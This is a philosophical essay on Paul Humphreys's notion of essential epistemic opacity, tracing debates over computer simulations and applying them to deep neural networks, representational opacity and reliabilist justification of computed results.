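# Essential epistemic opacity: Paul Humphreys's concept and the opacity of deep learning

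## Humphreys's definition of essential epistemic opacity

In the philosophy of science, a process is essentially epistemically opaque to an agent when the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent to know everything in the process that matters for knowledge. Humphreys introduced the term to describe computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Philosophers have since applied it to deep neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence.

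Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) studied logic and physics at Sussex, then philosophy and statistics at Stanford, and taught at the University of Virginia from 1978 to 2021. His department's memorial page, *Paul Humphreys (2022)*, lists computer simulation, emergence, probabilistic causality and scientific explanation among his subjects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Scientists often begin with equations for how a system, such as a storm or a galaxy, changes. They divide continuous time and space into small pieces, and the computer calculates each state from the one just before it. Other simulations have no overall equations. Instead, the programmer gives each of many individuals a few local rules and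 observes the resulting pattern. Humphreys counts code as a simulation only while a machine is running it, so when he calls simulations opaque, he means the running process.

A deep neural network also performs a great deal of arithmetic, but its equations do not come from a theory of the subject. It has many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not choose the final weights. To that extent, they do not decide how the network solves its problem.

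### The dispute with Frigg and Reiss

Humphreys wrote the 2009 paper as a reply to Frigg and Reiss (2009), who argued in *The philosophy of simulation*, published in the same volume of *Synthese*, that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". They took four claims from the literature: that simulations create a kind of parallel world for experiments, that they demand a new epistemology, that they demand a new account of how models relate to phenomena, and that simulating lies somewhere between theorising and experimenting. They held that each claim is either wrong or just as true of older methods. For example, researchers who test a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel also study one system to learn about another. Frigg and Reiss thought any problems peculiar to simulation were mostly mathematical or psychological.

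Humphreys readily rejects the idea of parallel worlds, which he had never believed in. But he thinks Frigg and Reiss have missed what is different about computational methods in epistemology and in the application of models. These methods, he writes, "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". From Locke and Hume to Quine and Kuhn, philosophers had with few exceptions treated knowledge as something that human beings produce, possess and assess. In a growning number of sciences, machines are now better authorities than people. People therefore have to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, a problem Humphreys calls the anthropocentric predicament.

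The predicament arises only while humans are involved. Humphreys therefore distinguishes a hybrid scenario, in which people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, from an automated scenario, in which machines do all of it. He finds the automated scenario more philosophically interesting, but he limits the paper to the hybrid one, where he expects science to stay in the near term. In the hybrid scenario, nobody can ignore the limits of human cognition. Essential epistemic opacity is the first of four new issues that he says come with the predicament. The others are the relation between a computational representation and its application, the time computation takes, and the need to ask what is possible in practice, not only in principle.

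### The two definitions

A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if some epistemically relevant element of the process is unknown to X at t. It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if the nature of X makes it impossible for X to know all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process.

Both properties are relative to an agent. The same run of a program may be opaque to a visitor but transparent to the engineer who wrote the program. X need not be human, and an agent with a different memory and speed would have different limits. Philosophers who call simulations opaque without qualification usually mean opaque to people. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, suggests reading "opaque" on its own as "opaque to a human being", or to a scientist of average ability.

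Only the weaker definition refers to a time t, because what an agent knows can change. A student who has not read the code today may read it tomorrow, and the process will then no longer be opaque to them. The stronger definition has no t because study does not change an agent's nature. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro concludes that essential epistemic opacity is a special case of the weaker notion. This is logically correct, since what X cannot know, X does not know at any time, so every essentially opaque process is also opaque in the weaker sense at every moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in February 2026, follows the philosopher Ramón Alvarado in calling it a different kind of opacity, since the obstacle comes from the agent's nature rather than circumstances and so blocks every agent of the same nature. Alvarado's point is compatible with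 San Pedro's logic because it concerns the source of the ignorance.

Humphreys's definition requires only that an agent cannot know all the relevant elements of a process, so each element may still be knowable on its own. For example, a person with a pencil can check any single addition in a simulation, but nobody can check every one. In the looser wording of his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, which Beisbart quotes, Humphreys called a simulation opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify "most steps in the process". Under the 2009 definitions, a single unknown element is enough. In a footnote to them, Humphreys explains that the book used only one notion of opacity and that he now finds it useful to separate a weaker and a stronger sense. He leaves definitions of "partially" and "fully" opaque to any reader who wants them.

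Humphreys's only definition of "epistemically relevant element" is in the same footnote, where he says that it depends on the kind of process. He gives two examples. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification of the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to write down. Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output in order to know that the display shows something real. Neither example settles what counts in a simulation, so others have had to fill the gap. Kathleen Creel asks separately about a system's algorithm, its code and its particular runs. Zednik proposes that an element is relevant if the agent knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the output. Taken literally, this proposal fails, because no relevant element could be unknown and nothing would ever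 be opaque. It makes sense without the requirement that the agent already knows the element, and it then ties relevance to explanation.

### What "impossible" means

Humphreys cannot mean logical impossibility, since we can imagine without contradiction a person who lives long enough and remembers enough to check every step of a climate simulation. He attributes the opacity to the speed and complexity of the computations, which "in practice" prevent any person or team from repeating or following them. Frigg and Reiss talk of a future computer that calculates every state in no time at all, which Humphreys dismisses as a "philosophical fantasy". A processor that performs a billion operations a second completes a trillion in about seventeen minutes. A person who checked one operation a second, without sleep, would need nearly 32,000 years to check them all.

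Zednik takes the practical impossibility to depend on an agent's limited time, money and computing power, among other resources, and infers that techniques which use those resources more efficiently can shrink the range of what is impossible. This reading suits a paper about methods for explaining AI systems, but it fits poorly with the phrase "given the nature of X". A research budget is not part of an agent's nature, and if a larger grant would end the opacity, it is hard to see why that opacity should count as essential.

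Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, consider which kind of possibility the definition needs. Logical possibility is too permissive, for the reason just given. Metaphysical possibility would require an account of human essence, which they think nobody could supply except by dogmatic decree. Physical possibility would first require choosing a physical theory. They settle on what they call a common-sense reading, in which the agent is a human being who acts in finite time and space with finite mental capacities. In support, they quote a sentence from a 2011 text by Humphreys that appears only in part in the 2009 paper. The full sentence says that humans can no more be given unbounded memory and arbitrary computational speed "in principle" than they can see atoms. Humphreys therefore treats human finitude as a limit in principle, not as a practical limit that more resources might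 remove.

This seems the best available reading, but "finite" by itself is too weak. Any simulation that halts has finitely many steps, and some finite agent could check them all. The definition needs an agent with roughly a human lifespan and pace of thought. That makes the boundary vague, but the vagueness matters little when the processes in question are so far beyond it.

Another of Humphreys's remarks raises a bigger problem. Frigg and Reiss had supposed that mathematicians might one day find a new class of functions to solve a model that now requires a computer, and had argued that the model's relation to the world would stay the same. Humphreys replies that the relation would change. Given an analytic solution (a formula derived by ordinary mathematics), the epistemic opacity of the relation between model and application "would disappear". A theorem could therefore remove the opacity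 without any change in human nature.

San Pedro's main example shows how this might happen. Take a pendulum of length L that swings under gravity g, at an angle θ from the vertical. Its equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

which San Pedro treats as a case for numerical simulation. For small swings sin θ is nearly equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives a linear equation with the solution

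θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

where θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing. A student can follow every line of the derivation. San Pedro infers that modellers can transform an opaque process into a transparent one, and that simulations are therefore not necessarily opaque to humans. An obvious objection is that the second process is no longer a computer simulation. San Pedro replies that the choice of approximations belongs to simulating in the broad sense of the word, and that filling a table with values of the cosine is also computation. San Pedro admits, too, that the modeller's expert knowledge may only absorb the opacity and not eliminate it.

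The example supports only the smaller conclusion that essential epistemic opacity belongs to a process in relation to an agent, not to the question the process answers. People may always find another route to the answer. The numerical run for large swings is as hard to check as it ever was, but nobody needs it for small swings any more. Nobody strictly needs it for large swings either, because mathematicians have had an exact solution since the nineteenth century. That solution uses Jacobi's elliptic functions, which are the sort of new class that Frigg and Reiss imagine. Humphreys claims no more than this smaller conclusion when he falls back on saying that computational methods are unavoidable "during our era".

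### Durán and Formanek's reconstruction

Durán and Formanek are the source of a common explanation of essential epistemic opacity, that a computation contains more steps of justification than any human can survey. Humphreys's own definitions contain neither "justification" nor "survey". Durán and Formanek argue that a process with epistemically relevant elements must be more than a series of causes and effects. They take it to be a justification, something like an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, in which the steps are the relevant elements.

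They then identify two ways an agent could fail to know the steps. The agent may lack access to them, because the machine produces and discards them too quickly or because they exceed the agent's memory. Or the agent may have access but be unable to check them against the rules. For the second case they borrow the term "surveyable" from the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, who applied it to mathematical proofs after Appel and Haken had needed a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. A justification is surveyable if and only if it is finite in length and the agent can check it in finite time. A process is epistemically opaque, then, unless the agent has access to all the steps of the justification and can survey them. It is essentially epistemically opaque when the agent's nature makes this impossible.

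They illustrate the idea with a very small program that prints "hello world" on a screen. If you know the logical circuits of the processor and the rest of the hardware, and you write the program in machine code, its execution is not opaque to you, because you can justify every step from what you already know. You don't need to go back to first principles each time. Someone who understands how a half-adder works (a circuit that adds two binary digits) may treat its operation as a single justified step. What counts as a step depends on what the agent has learned, much as it does with Humphreys's trivial line in a proof. For larger programs, the justification would still exist but would take too long to give.

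Durán and Formanek's reconstruction is clearer than Humphreys's definition, and it has some basis in Humphreys, who writes that no human can "examine and justify every element" of the computation. But it also changes his concept. Humphreys's weaker definition concerned what an agent does not know at a given time, while in the reconstruction even the weaker notion concerns what the agent *cannot* survey. Durán and Formanek notice this, and say the remaining difference between the weaker and essential notions is that one concerns a generic agent and the other a human agent. For a student who could read the code but has not done so, the computation was opaque by Humphreys's weaker standard and is no longer clearly opaque by theirs. They also narrow the topic to checking, which prepares for their answer to the sceptic, computational reliabilism, which holds that scientists may have good grounds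 for trusting a reliable process that they cannot survey.

### Modular software, understanding and degrees

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that bad engineering, not size, makes software opaque to people. Scientists who build large models often patch code together to get it running, and the shortcuts cause problems later. He cites a study of one large, long-lived system in which defects that spanned several components took more than twenty times as many changes to correct as defects within one component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. A well-designed program consists of modules with clean boundaries, so its builders can find and repair errors one module at a time. Newman grants that nobody can follow every possible path of execution from beginning to end, but he argues that good architecture makes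 this unnecessary.

Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also produces opacity. Programmers practise information hiding, which means they deliberately conceal details that are essential at a lower level of the machine but inessential at the level where they are working. A programmer who relies on this may be unable to relate the program to what happens physically in the computer. The reply is correct, but they need to show that the opacity is essential, and information hiding doesn't show this because someone could look up the hidden details. Also, if a detail is inessential to the work at hand, it is not obvious that it was epistemically relevant.

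Newman concedes that no human can go through the whole computation, the fact on which Humphreys relies, but denies that it matters. Humphreys's own 2004 book gives Newman some support. In an abstract on opacity in AI, Hajo Greif quotes it for the idea that transparency is an ability to break the process between inputs and outputs into "modular steps". A well-built simulation may be transparent to its makers if the relevant elements are modules, but it is not if they are individual operations, however tidy the code.

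Beisbart turns this uncertainty into a dilemma. If we divide a simulation coarsely, say into the solution of the equations for each moment, the elements are clearly relevant, but there are few enough that a scientist can know their results. If we divide it into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each of them matters. He thinks Durán and Formanek escape the dilemma because a person could not check the whole run by hand, however it is divided. But he objects that they, like Humphreys, define opacity too narrowly.

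Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and that at the step before it exceeded 0.8 while two others exceeded 0.1. She may still not grasp that the earlier values are the *reason* for the later one, and she may be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. Susan lacks understanding, and the simulation remains opaque to her in the ordinary sense of the word. Beisbart therefore treats opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. One of his examples is the British climate model HadCM3, which predicted that the average sea level would rise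 by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Climate scientists can know in outline why the model produced this figure, from the initial conditions, the model's dynamics and tests that the program solves its equations properly. It is much harder for them to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

A defender of Humphreys can answer part of this objection. Humphreys left "relevant element" open, so the connections between steps might count as elements, in which case Susan does not know them all. But the counterfactual questions concern runs that never took place, so no list of the elements of the actual process will contain the answers. Beisbart is therefore right that someone can know a process fully and still not understand it. It does not follow that his concept should replace Humphreys's. Whether people can check a result is a different question from whether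 they can explain it, and difficulty for the average scientist is weaker than impossibility for any human being. Beisbart drops the impossibility on purpose, because it would mean that nobody could ever overcome opacity, but Humphreys's claim about the limits of human knowers depends on it.

The word "all" may still make opacity far too common. If one unknown element is enough, nearly everything is opaque to nearly everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the workings of one's own computer and how a printer binds a book. Calling a particular machine opaque in this sense therefore tells us almost nothing about it. The stronger definition excludes cases that a little study would resolve, but it also contains the word "all", so it would cover a process with a single unknowable step as well as a process of a trillion steps.

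San Pedro answers that opacity comes in degrees. A process can become less opaque to an agent who learns more about it, it can be more opaque to one person than to another, and one process can be more opaque than another to the same person. If a process is essentially epistemically opaque to an agent, study and skill can lower its opacity, but the agent's nature prevents them from ever bringing it to zero. This removes most of the objection's force, since the interesting question about a simulation becomes how much of it is out of reach and whether modellers can reduce that amount. However, San Pedro does not say how to measure the degrees. Counting the unknown elements will not give a measure until somebody has defined an element, because the same hour of computing can be counted as one solved equation or as several trillion additions.

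## What is opaque in a deep neural network

Engineers who train large neural networks often cannot say why a network gives the output it does. Greif points out that one might naively expect computer models to be clear examples of transparency, because an algorithm is by definition a finite sequence of unambiguous steps. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can print all its weights, and a computer can log every operation the network performs on a given input. Either this record is too long for a person to read, or it does not contain the knowledge the engineers lack.

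With a very small network, neither problem arises. Take one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 (off) or 1 (on), two hidden units between input and output, and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Here the non-linear function is max(0, …), which replaces negative numbers with zero. If both inputs are off, h₁, h₂ and y are all 0. If only one is on, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1. If both are on, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 0. The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise.

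You can also see how the network does this. The unit h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ is active only when both are on, and the output cancels the count in that case. From this explanation you can also predict results beyond the four cases. For instance, two inputs of one half each would also give 1, because the output depends only on their sum.

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and they have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters (Søgaard 2024, *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*). A network that uses all its parameters for every token performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a network with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At one operation a second, a person would need over 6,000 years to compute a single token and more than three million years to compute a reply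 of 500 tokens.

### Arithmetic and features

A neural network has two plausible candidates for Humphreys's epistemically relevant elements. One is the arithmetic, meaning the individual multiplications, additions and thresholds. The other is what the learned features do and why they support the output. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or group of units responds to, such as "both inputs are on" in the small network, or perhaps a curved edge in an image classifier.

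If the arithmetic is what matters, size alone makes a large network essentially opaque to people, because nobody could go through all the steps in a lifetime. This opacity doesn't depend on learning, since an equally long calculation that people had programmed by hand would be just as opaque.

Checking a network's arithmetic does not necessarily reveal which features it used. Someone who checked all 2 × 10¹¹ operations would know that the computer had multiplied and added correctly, but might still not know whether the network had labelled a scan as cancer because of a tumour or because of some non-medical mark in the image, an error that Ratti (2026) gives as an example in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. That person would be in the same position as Beisbart's Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation but not the reasons for its outcome.

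Simulations are usually easier to understand in this respect, because their steps derive from a model that people wrote. A meteorologist who cannot check every addition in a simulated storm can still say that a certain variable stands for air pressure and defend the equation that updates it. However, climate modellers often add kludges, local fixes that make the code work but have no basis in theory, and Creel warns in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that these may change the algorithm itself. Still, kludges are exceptions in a program whose other parts have reasons behind them, whereas nobody chose any of a trained network's weights for that kind of reason.

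### Algorithm, code and run

Creel thinks Humphreys misdescribes the source of opacity. He says computations are too fast for people to follow, but she replies that this is true of even the simplest sum on a modern computer, which anyone can check afterwards from the code and the logs. In a large program the obstacle is the number of steps, which slowing the machine down would not reduce. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs*, nevertheless defines a process as opaque if the responsible decision-maker cannot survey its steps in a timely manner. The two views are compatible, since Creel is talking about the speed of the machine and Schliesser about whether the steps can be surveyed before someone must act, as when a doctor needs a diagnosis today.

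Creel also argues that Humphreys set too low a standard for transparency in his 2004 book, where he equated it with the ability to break a process into acceptable modular steps. A person can trace the path of execution through any program, and most modern code is already divided into functions. But someone may know what every function does and still not see how the functions combine to carry out the algorithm. Tracing one input to its output shows even less, because a program may have a single easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message, and be impenetrable everywhere else.

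Creel takes the 2009 definition to be equivalent to the earlier account, because Humphreys still explains it in terms of steps. If so, her objection applies to both. But the definition mentions only relevant elements. If these include what the steps accomplish together, a person who has merely traced the steps does not know all the relevant elements, and the process is still opaque to that person, as Creel thinks it should be.

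She proposes distinguishing three kinds of knowledge. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out. Programmers can lack it after genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly mutates and recombines pieces of code and keeps the versions that do best at a task. They may know what class the resulting algorithm belongs to without knowing which algorithm it is.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model with two standard cosmology packages, compared the results and found coding errors that the field had not noticed. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, which nobody could discover by reading the program. Creel holds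 that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

In her view, a trained network is not functionally transparent to people. Engineers know the learning algorithm because they wrote it, but they do not know the algorithm the network has learned. Given the weights and an image, they could trace the response of every neuron in a small network, and in that sense they would know how the code works. But they would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed.

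Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, adopts Creel's scheme but concludes that deep networks also lack structural transparency, since it is unclear whether or how the weights implement any high-level rules. The disagreement depends on what "algorithm" means. If it means the layer-by-layer arithmetic, engineers know exactly how the code realises it. If it means the rules the network has learned, Duede is right, because nobody can know how the weights realise those rules without knowing what the rules are. But in that case structural transparency depends on functional transparency, so Creel's three forms of transparency are not fully independent.

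### Size or nonlinearity

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli grades systems by how much access they give a trained expert. A system is *tractable* if it consists of computable operations, as every program does. It is *intelligible* if the expert can inspect it part by part, and *fathomable* if the expert can take in the whole at once, which means working through every calculation in a reasonable time.

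| System | Examples | Tractable | Intelligible | Fathomable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | simple linear regression | yes | yes | yes |
| Intermediate | extended regressions, long rule lists, boosted decision trees, random forests | yes | yes | no |
| Complex | convolutional networks, support vector machines, humans | yes | no | no |

A decision tree is a nested series of if-then questions, and a random forest combines many such trees. Zerilli puts humans in the same row as neural networks because he thinks both resist explanation in the same way. The vision scientist David Marr described cases in which so many processes act together that their interaction has no simpler description, and Zerilli suggests that human expertise may be like this. Søgaard thinks people are in one respect more opaque than neural networks. A doctor may be wrong about her own reasons for a diagnosis, and nobody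 can find them by examining her brain, whereas anyone with access to a network can inspect its operations.

Zerilli claims that the opacity of networks is "categorically different" from that of large linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Nobody can take in a linear model with a million inputs, but only because memory and attention are limited, and anyone can still look up the effect of a single input. In a network, the effect of one input depends on the others. In the small network above, turning on x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is off and lowers it by 1 if x₂ is on. Such interactions are practically impossible to disentangle in a large network, and Zerilli infers that its opacity is, in a sense, one of principle.

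This inference is hard to accept. It is also practically impossible for people to fathom the large linear model, so practical impossibility cannot by itself mark a difference in kind. Zerilli also says that a large model stays intelligible as long as it is linear, but in his table he counts rule lists, boosted trees and random forests as intelligible, even though they are not linear.

In a thought experiment, Søgaard starts from a model that people generally regard as transparent, adds one property of deep networks, and asks whether the result is opaque. His starting models are a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier, which treats each piece of evidence as independent and combines the probabilities. He considers two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is *training-opaque*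 if they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters.

Size is enough to produce inference-opacity. A person can explain how a classifier labelled a short film review by saying that eight favourable words outweigh four unfavourable ones. With enough relevant words, nobody can keep all the reasons in mind, although the method is the same. But size does not produce training-opacity, because even in a huge naive Bayes classifier, each parameter is a simple statistic that someone can compute from the data.

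Continuity, nonlinearity and what Søgaard calls instrumentality produce neither kind of opacity. Small naive Bayes classifiers are transparent even though they work with continuous probabilities, and so are small decision trees, which are nonlinear. One of his trees outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders, which is the small network's function with the outputs reversed. Instrumentality is the use of internal variables that have no defined meaning. Søgaard thinks it is harmless in a small model, since people combine variables all the time. For example, momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density.

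The last property, incrementality, means that training adjusts the parameters after each small batch of data, so the result can depend on the order of the batches. This makes even a network with two parameters training-opaque, unless the algorithm guarantees the same result for every order. Incrementality does not make the network inference-opaque, because a random draw could in principle produce the same weights without training, and two identical networks must be equally easy to understand.

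These results count against Zerilli's emphasis on nonlinearity. Søgaard also gives the example of a rule that reports "confident" whenever a small model's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The rule is non-linear but easy to understand. However, because he adds the properties one at a time, he could miss a kind of opacity that needs several of them together. He replies that incrementally trained random forests are also large and instrumental, and that people often call them transparent. This does not help him, because by his own result a large forest is opaque, and the forests he calls clearly transparent are small. His stronger evidence is that he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, which suggests that size is necessary for this opacity but not that it is the whole explanation.

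In a naive Bayes classifier with a million words, each parameter has a plain meaning, such as how often a word occurs in favourable reviews. The classifier is opaque only because the sum is too long for a person to work through. In a neural network of the same size, people also do not know what the parts do, and they cannot find out by examining the weights one at a time, because the inputs interact. Zerilli is therefore right that the two differ in a further way, but nonlinearity creates this difference only in combination with size and with units to which nobody has assigned a meaning.

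### The opacity of training

The philosopher Florian Boge makes a distinction close to Søgaard's, between how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Greif describes how-opacity more broadly, as a lack of insight into how the model operates. Boge considers what-opacity unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts that deep networks are special in this way, because other learning methods share the properties that make networks opaque.

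Part of what Søgaard calls training-opacity arises because developers often do not record the order in which they feed data to a network. This part is epistemic opacity in Humphreys's weaker sense, and better logs would reduce it. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that learning would still be opaque to researchers who had the learning algorithm, its settings, the data and the source code, because a network in training behaves like the complex systems that natural scientists study.

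One reason is feedback, since each adjustment of a weight depends on the current values of all the weights and affects later adjustments of the others. Researchers have struggled to find a workable theory of this process for realistic networks, so they rely on experiments. Training is also sensitive to how developers choose the random starting weights. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network settled on a solution with one method of choosing them but not with another that differed in a single parameter. Finally, small changes in the data can have large effects. In another study, researchers altered one training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the trained network changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

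Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is due neither to lack of access nor to the limits of cognition. Their case is good on access but weaker on cognition, because much of their evidence is that even experts cannot predict the effect of a change before they run the training. An agent who could do the whole calculation mentally would predict it, though perhaps without the understanding Stein and Raidl have in mind, which does not rely on exact calculation. To that extent, learning opacity still depends on the nature of the agent, as Humphreys's notion of essential opacity requires.

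### Representational opacity

Humphreys later introduced a separate concept, representational opacity. He and Rafael Alvarado (not Ramón Alvarado) used it in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017), an essay on the cultural and economic effects of very large data sets. In a passage that Ratti quotes, they discuss representations whose features "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and ask whether some of them are permanently unknowable. Humphreys returned to the idea in texts from 2020 and 2021. According to Bertolaso and Sterpetti, in *Introduction. Human Perspectives on the Quest for Knowledge*, he developed it by analogy with epistemic opacity and compared the problem of a network's internal representations with the debate over scientific realism, which is about whether successful theories truly describe things nobody can observe.

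According to Ratti, Humphreys calls a network's internal representations implicit and distributed. They are implicit because people need an inference or transformation to work out what they refer to, and often do not know which one. They are distributed because many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps to represent many features. In most scientific models, by contrast, a single variable stands for a single thing, such as temperature. Psychiatrists who prepare brain scans for analysis can choose variables that their field understands, such as cortical thickness, but the variables a network constructs from the pixels may match nothing in psychiatry.

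There is some evidence for such a mismatch. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) cites research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. This research suggests that networks use features that people ignore. Networks can also solve simple classification tasks through shortcuts, without any abstract concept. So a network need not learn human concepts to succeed, though people may still be able to grasp the features it does learn.

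Ratti accepts that learned representations can be opaque, but argues that this matters only for some purposes. He thinks biologists in cancer genomics cannot turn a large learned model into an account of a disease's mechanism. They can still use it to sort tumours into types and compare the results with clinical and laboratory measurements. If he is right, which elements are relevant depends on what people want to do with the output as well as on the kind of process.

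Representational opacity concerns what the resulting model represents, whereas the 2009 definition concerned the elements of a process. It arises from a mismatch with human concepts, not from the speed and complexity of the computation. A person with unlimited time and memory could check all the arithmetic and still have no concept for what a group of units represents. One could fit this idea under the 2009 definition by counting the content of the representations among the relevant elements, but it would then be much harder to show that the opacity is essential. Simple division shows that nobody can check 2 × 10¹¹ operations by hand, but no comparable calculation shows that human nature prevents people from learning a new concept.

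## Justified belief in the results of an opaque process

If nobody can check the operations behind a computed result, it may seem that nobody has good reason to believe the result. Durán and Formanek see this sceptical worry behind the whole discussion of opacity. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is justified in believing a computed result only if they can survey the steps that led to it.
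2. No human being can survey the steps of a large computation.
3. Therefore, no human being is justified in believing the result of a large computation.

The conclusion follows, and large computations have so many steps that it is hard to deny that people cannot survey them. Anyone who wants to keep believing weather forecasts must therefore deny that justification requires surveying. Mathematicians have faced a similar problem. They cannot examine every natural number, but they believe that every composite number has a prime factorisation because a proof by induction covers all the numbers. Durán and Formanek point out that a sceptic can then ask what justifies induction.

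Humphreys himself did not accept the sceptical conclusion. He wrote in *Extending Ourselves* that computational science must stop insisting on transparency, and that the prospects of finding a replacement were "not hopeless" (quoted in Durán 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*).

### Computational reliabilism

As a replacement, Durán and Formanek propose a version of process reliabilism, a theory of justification that the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine, whose next cup will probably be good too. Durán and Formanek apply the idea to computer simulations in a principle they label (CR). Under this principle, which does not mention surveying, a person's belief about the results of a simulation is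 justified if the person came to it because of that simulation and the simulation is reliable.

It also does not help us tell which simulations are reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability, one of which is verification and validation. In verification, developers check that the program correctly solves the equations of the underlying model, and in validation they compare its results with measurements of the real system.

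Another is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and check whether they give the same result. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy with two programs, one that represented individual people and their contacts and one that divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same peak time, though the regional one predicted that 5–10% more of the population would be infected. Durán and Formanek think this agreement gives researchers good reason to believe the predicted timing. It does give some reason, but both programs started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake in those would have affected both results.

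Their other two sources are a technique's history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts, who choose the assumptions and judge whether a result falls within the expected range. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. But they accept that climate scientists, who have too little data for thorough validation, must rely on it heavily.

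Goldman does not require believers to know that their process is reliable. Someone who learns from a textbook that 2 + 2 = 4 need not show that algebra can be trusted. Durán and Formanek think this ignores much of what scientists do, since scientists put great effort into testing their methods. They therefore keep Goldman's rule for belief in the result, but add that anyone who calls a simulation reliable must give reasons, and that the methods behind those reasons must also be reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may use a random-number generator to choose the starting positions. If the generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, so the researchers need reasons to trust the generator, and then reasons to trust their tests of it. In a footnote, Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

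The regress also arises outside computing. A laboratory checks its thermometer against a better one, and at some point it stops checking. A sceptic can ask for further grounds at each check, and computational reliabilism has no final answer. To block the sceptical argument, it only needs to show that people can have grounds for believing a result without having surveyed the steps that produced it.

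### From simulations to machine learning

Developers can verify the code of a storm simulation against its equations, but they usually have nothing comparable for a network that finds tumours in scans. They can check that the software does arithmetic correctly and runs the intended training algorithm. However, nobody has written down the function from pixels to tumours that the network is supposed to compute, and if somebody had, there would usually be no need to train a network. Developers therefore have to rely more on validation, mostly by testing the network on labelled examples that were not used in training.

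Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. On their view, doctors can be justified in believing that an opaque program has calculated the right dose of chemotherapy if the program is reliable. They say some of the four sources need adjusting for medical AI, and put most weight on expert knowledge. They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a program reliably detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups may accept the prediction, but its reliability does not settle what they should do.

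Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, sorts the evidence for reliability into three types: the system's technical performance, the scientific concepts and theories its makers built into it, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. He argues that good performance is not enough. His main example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained to tell criminals from non-criminals in more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to about 48%, as one would expect if the original result was not just overfitting. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". Durán replies that the network contains no theory of crime, and that what makes someone a criminal depends on laws and social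 conditions.

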